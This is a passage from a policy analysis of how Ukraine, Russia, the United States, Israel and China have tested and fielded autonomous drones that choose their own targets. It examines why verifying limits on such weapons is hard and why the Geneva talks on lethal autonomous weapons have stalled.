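In Ukraine, practice moved before the official rule did, as Bode and Huelss would expect. There is some evidence that official standards can hold under pressure. The defence ministry still requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, and Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone unit, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control, according to the Ukrainian site Glavcom. But the same article reports that officials are discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule. Fedorov has also described tests in Crimea, in the months before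 his July interview, of a drone that picks its own targets. The ministry was therefore probably testing the weapon while its own rules prohibited full autonomy, though it may have granted an exception.

Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh thinks the human-in-the-loop standard protects little. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls it "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This is too sweeping, since a soldier who marks one howitzer and releases a Lancet has clearly made a choice, but it is a fair worry about an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day.

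Rivals may also match one another. "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can ensure it," Fedorov said in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, a profile published while he was minister. He compared autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons, which in his view protect the countries that own them. The comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because an enemy knows they exist and roughly what they would do, but nobody can credibly display target-selection software to an enemy. Rivals can also match one another without copying, as Russia did when it answered jamming partly with fibre-optic cables, which need no autonomy.

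Still, a government that expects its enemy to use such drones will hesitate to promise not to use them. Russia tested its target-choosing Molniya drones from May to July 2026, while Ukraine was testing its own drone in Crimea. Neither side needed to see the other's results to continue, and each could now cite the other's tests as a reason to do so.

### Monitoring and the secrecy of code

Even governments that want a mutual limit have to be able to check that the other side is complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the difficulty of doing this usually prevents agreements. Two rivals might both gain by building fewer weapons, but each would have to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, and an inspector who sees that much may also learn how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals cheating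 without exposing too much. Counting large missiles was tolerable because knowing how many there were did little to help an enemy stop one in flight.

Counting drones would not show whether they choose their own targets, so an inspector would have to read the software. The software would also show which shapes the drone recognizes, and an enemy could use that to disguise a howitzer. Inspection would also risk the software being copied. CSIS reports that rivals can replicate drone hardware within weeks and that Ukrainian developers encrypt their AI software to keep their lead, so those developers are unlikely to open it to a Russian inspector.

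The weapons' code was just as hard to inspect before anyone had flown it, but fielding makes secrecy more valuable because an enemy is now working on countermeasures every week. Coe and Vaynman's account therefore suggests that a limit on LAWS was always going to be hard to verify and that war makes verification harder.

Strikes without a data link also leave fewer records. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), notes that there may be no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia drones were an exception because investigators could read their files, but Russia could encrypt the files on future drones.

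Some rules would be easier to check than others. If states required every attack drone to have a working link that lets someone stop it, Ukrainian engineers could look for a receiver in the wreckage, as they already do with the V2U. But a crew could easily cheat by fitting a modem and never using it, and armies would object that they want autonomy because jamming cuts the link. States could instead require the launching unit to keep the mission file, which lists the area, time limit and target types. That would help a government investigate its own soldiers but would not help an enemy check compliance.

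A limit can work without verification when armies have little interest in the weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers did. But armies want drones that keep working when the radio link fails, so a limit on those may not work without verification.

### Why fielding first might help

The more optimistic arguments start from the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that regulators learn more about a technology once it is in use. In 2018 negotiators could only imagine a drone that is given a rough destination and picks a target there. Since August 2026 they have had a published example from Zaporizhzhia, and the GGE's wording does not settle whether the crew chose the target when it chose the petrol station. Drafters in 2027 can test each proposed sentence against that case.

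But this knowledge is shared very unevenly. The public details of Russian drones come mainly from Ukrainians who took them apart. The armies that know most about how often their own software picks the wrong object have not brought those figures to Geneva, and Coe and Vaynman's reasoning explains why they might withhold them. Delegates therefore learn more from accidents and wreckage than from the people who build the weapons.

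Harm may create pressure for rules, as harm from landmines did in the 1990s. The New York Times published its Zaporizhzhia investigation on 24 August 2026, one week before the GGE's last session. The group then removed provisions from the text, including the ban on LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the First Committee's vote in October was much like earlier ones. One case proves little, and a week is very little time to change a government's instructions, but nothing suggests that the deaths changed the position of any delegation that was asking for cuts.

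Autonomous weapons are also likely to create less pressure for an agreement than mines did. A mine victim's injury shows what caused it, but only a forensic engineer could distinguish someone killed by a drone that chose its own target from the hundreds of civilians killed by piloted drones. Campaigners would have to prove that the drone chose its own target before they could use each case.

Fielding also gives states something to trade. Governments seldom give up much in exchange for limits on a weapon that has not been built, and the Soviet Union and the United States limited missiles that both already had in quantity. Such a bargain requires both sides to have comparable forces and to be able to count what the other gives up. Russia and Ukraine may have comparable drones, but they are at war. China has not shown other states what it would be trading. The most plausible bargain would limit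 where weapons are used instead of what software they run. For example, two states could promise not to send drones over cities without a link to a pilot, because each side could examine the wreckage there.

### Whose drones killed in the August 2026 reports

Two stories about autonomous killing in Ukraine circulated in August 2026, one about Russian drones and the other about Ukrainian ones. Their headlines were easy to confuse.

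New Scientist had first reported the Ukrainian story on 10 June, based on a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone company Aero Center. Mako's article of 17 August and UNITED24 Media's of 19 August discussed it again. Kokhanovskyy said that in mid-2024, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters towards Russian lines. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognized. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones flown in afterwards showed that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit.

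His account is specific, but he is its only source. No video of the attack exists, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event organized by a Ukrainian embassy, and he sells AI-guided interceptors, so he has some interest in making Ukrainian drones sound advanced. But he described something his own government's rules forbid, which he seems unlikely to have invented for advertising. He also said nobody had adopted the technology widely. Mako calls the ten drones a small swarm, though nothing in the accounts shows that they exchanged information.

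The Russian story is the New York Times investigation of 24 August into the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) accurately describes these as the first known deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims to be first can be true, since Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly killed soldiers and the Russian Molniya killed civilians.

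If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine used an AI-enabled LAWS in combat during the first year of the GGE's three-year mandate, before anyone had publicly identified the V2U. A single experiment is not fielding, so it does not change when such weapons entered service, but it does undercut the idea that Russia necessarily went first. It also comes closest to the class of weapons that China calls unacceptable. By Kokhanovskyy's description, the drones could kill, worked without human control after the switch, could not be stopped and attacked everything they saw in their area, so only China's learning condition is clearly missing.

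### The United States, Ukraine and Israel on the same scale

A comparison limited to Russia and China could make them look exceptional. The table puts three other states on the same six stages.

| State | System | Who picks the target | Stage that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Targeting software in the 2026 war against Iran | Officers, from the software's recommendations | Combat use |
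| United States | Small attack drones in a Pentagon mass-purchase programme | Unclear from the order figures | Purchase |
| United States | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with fighters | People, according to the programme's stated design | Prototype |
| Ukraine | Drones with target lock | Operator | Fielding and combat use |
| Ukraine | Interceptor tested in the Kharkiv region | Operator approves the shot | Combat use, in a trial |
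| Ukraine | Drone without a pilot's link, used in Crimea | Software, according to Fedorov | Combat use without mass production |
| Israel | Harpy, which dives on radar signals | Software, without AI | Fielding |
| Israel | Targeting software in Gaza | Officers, from the software's recommendations | Combat use |

Ukraine has gone about as far as Russia with weapons that choose targets. Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, said the drone tested in Crimea has no radio connection to a pilot and that nobody has mass-produced it. It hit fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians, according to his account in the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net. No outsider has examined one of these drones, so the Ukrainian evidence is his word, while the Russian evidence includes readable code. Fedorov had a strong incentive to praise the weapon and deny that it harmed civilians.

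Other Ukrainian officials made more modest claims. In November 2025 the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that no interceptor could work alone yet, but that some devices could do parts of the job. In May 2026 the head of the presidential office, Kyrylo Budanov, spoke only of prototypes in RBC-Ukraine's *Smart autonomous drones will define future wars*. Budanov's description and Fedorov's can both be accurate, because an army can test prototypes in real strikes.

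A much larger plan remains unproven and was at most a concept with some preparation behind it. In *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, Thomas (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic based on two anonymous sources. The sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming. Preparations reportedly stopped in July, and a presidential official denied that the project existed.

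Ordinary Ukrainian drone production is better documented. A Pentagon official estimated in July that Ukraine would make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, about 500,000 a month, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. His own $1.1 billion programme will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027, less than two weeks of Ukrainian output. These figures do not show how many of the drones use AI. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

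The United States has gone furthest in using AI to recommend targets at high speed. Its published rule for its own weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Mako notes that the meaning of "appropriate" is unclear when jamming cuts the operator off.

Israel had the Harpy, which attacks without approval, before any of the other weapons discussed here reached the front, but the Harpy responds to radar signals and does not use AI recognition. Israel's use of decision-support software is more controversial. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported intelligence officers' claims that software had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that one officer spent about twenty seconds on each target. The Israeli military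 denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. According to the Greek site Infocom, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in Geneva in November 2026.

On this evidence, Russia is not clearly ahead of Ukraine, and China has shown less in combat than any of the other four. Russia and China still deserve attention because both can block a CCW agreement and Russia has refused more than any other country. But the United States can also block an agreement and also opposes binding rules, so an account covering only Russia and China would leave a large part of the delay unexplained.

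### Five answers

The ICRC, campaigners and most states want to negotiate binding rules now. About 100 countries had asked for them soon, Infocom reports. They argue that people must keep control over the use of force, that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably, and that each year of use makes these weapons harder to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to start work the Monday after the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told UNITED24 Media that clarity was needed. Their position depends on a rule written now still fitting the weapons of 2030, which is more likely for a rule about how commanders may use weapons than for a list of banned models, which would probably be out of date.

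Russia and the United States hold that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should apply it through its own reviews and orders. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that other states see gaps in accountability because the law binds people and states, not machines. Russia concludes from the same fact that there is no gap, since a commander who launches a drone stays responsible for it. Governments can easily change or ignore national rules, as the Crimean tests suggest, but these rules already exist and can go into detail that 128 governments would never agree on.

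Mako wants Washington to write clearer guidance on when people may leave the final decision to a machine, agree on definitions with its allies, and push for international standards on testing, evaluation and accountability instead of a total ban, which he thinks adversaries would ignore. The United States could realistically sign up to such standards, but Russia has never endorsed one on military AI.

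Fedorov wants to match rivals first. He argues that autonomous weapons save soldiers' lives in a country that has fewer soldiers, and that an army without cheap, smart weapons will not survive. He expects drones to end up fighting other drones. Ukraine's position makes his argument hard to dismiss, and Hoskins grants that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". It is less convincing as general advice, because every state that follows it gives its neighbours a reason to do the same. It also leaves open how the matching would end.

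Others would make a treaty outside the CCW without the main military powers. Infocom reports that some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready for this. An obvious core would be Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which jointly proposed negotiations in Geneva. Such a treaty would not need Russia's consent, and its members could adopt the production ban that the GGE dropped. The treaty would bind their armies and arms companies and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. The mine ban had a similar effect on many producers, though not on Russia, and several of its members later left when they felt threatened.

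A treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as its critics would say, would do little to restrain the states that own the weapons, but the prospect of one may still be useful. Russia wants the subject to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto, and it may concede a little in 2028 to keep it there. The threat only works if enough governments are seriously prepared to leave, so the treaty's supporters would have to spend two years preparing it while still negotiating with Russia in Geneva.

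### Three explanations for the delay

Observers explain thirteen years of slow progress in at least three ways, and each predicts something different.

Little evidence suggests that fast-changing technology has slowed the talks. If it had, delegates would keep reopening settled paragraphs because new drones no longer fit them. But in 2026 delegations were still arguing over "lethal" and human control, disputes that predate the V2U, and they settled the characterization during the months when Russian drones were changing fastest. The speed of the technology helps explain why the weapons arrived before the rules, but it is a weaker explanation for why the rules took so long.

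States that are obstructing the talks can be expected to raise objections unrelated to autonomous weapons and to make new demands when earlier ones are met. Russia's fight over observers fits the first pattern. Its treatment of definitions fits the second, because Moscow praised the September characterization but in November still listed terminology among the main tasks ahead. Obstruction explains the United States' conduct much less well, since its delegates proposed specific wording and joined the consensus.

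If governments object because they disagree about the law, their objections should be stable, and compromise wording should satisfy them at least sometimes. Britain's proposal to review only "material" changes to a weapon looks like this kind of disagreement, as does part of the American case against overlapping paragraphs. A government that sincerely believes existing law already forbids a certain attack loses nothing by writing that down, so its willingness to do so is a fair test of its sincerity.

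Such tests could be applied several times in the next two years. The GGE could ask each state to explain how its present law would treat the Zaporizhzhia case, without asking anyone to admit to it. India has already suggested comparing how states apply the agreed elements at home. A government with a real legal position could answer in a few pages. If Russia declined, or answered that states must first define artificial intelligence, obstruction would become the better explanation for its conduct. If the United States answered in detail and still refused a treaty, the disagreement would probably be about wanting freedom to act, which further legal work would not resolve.
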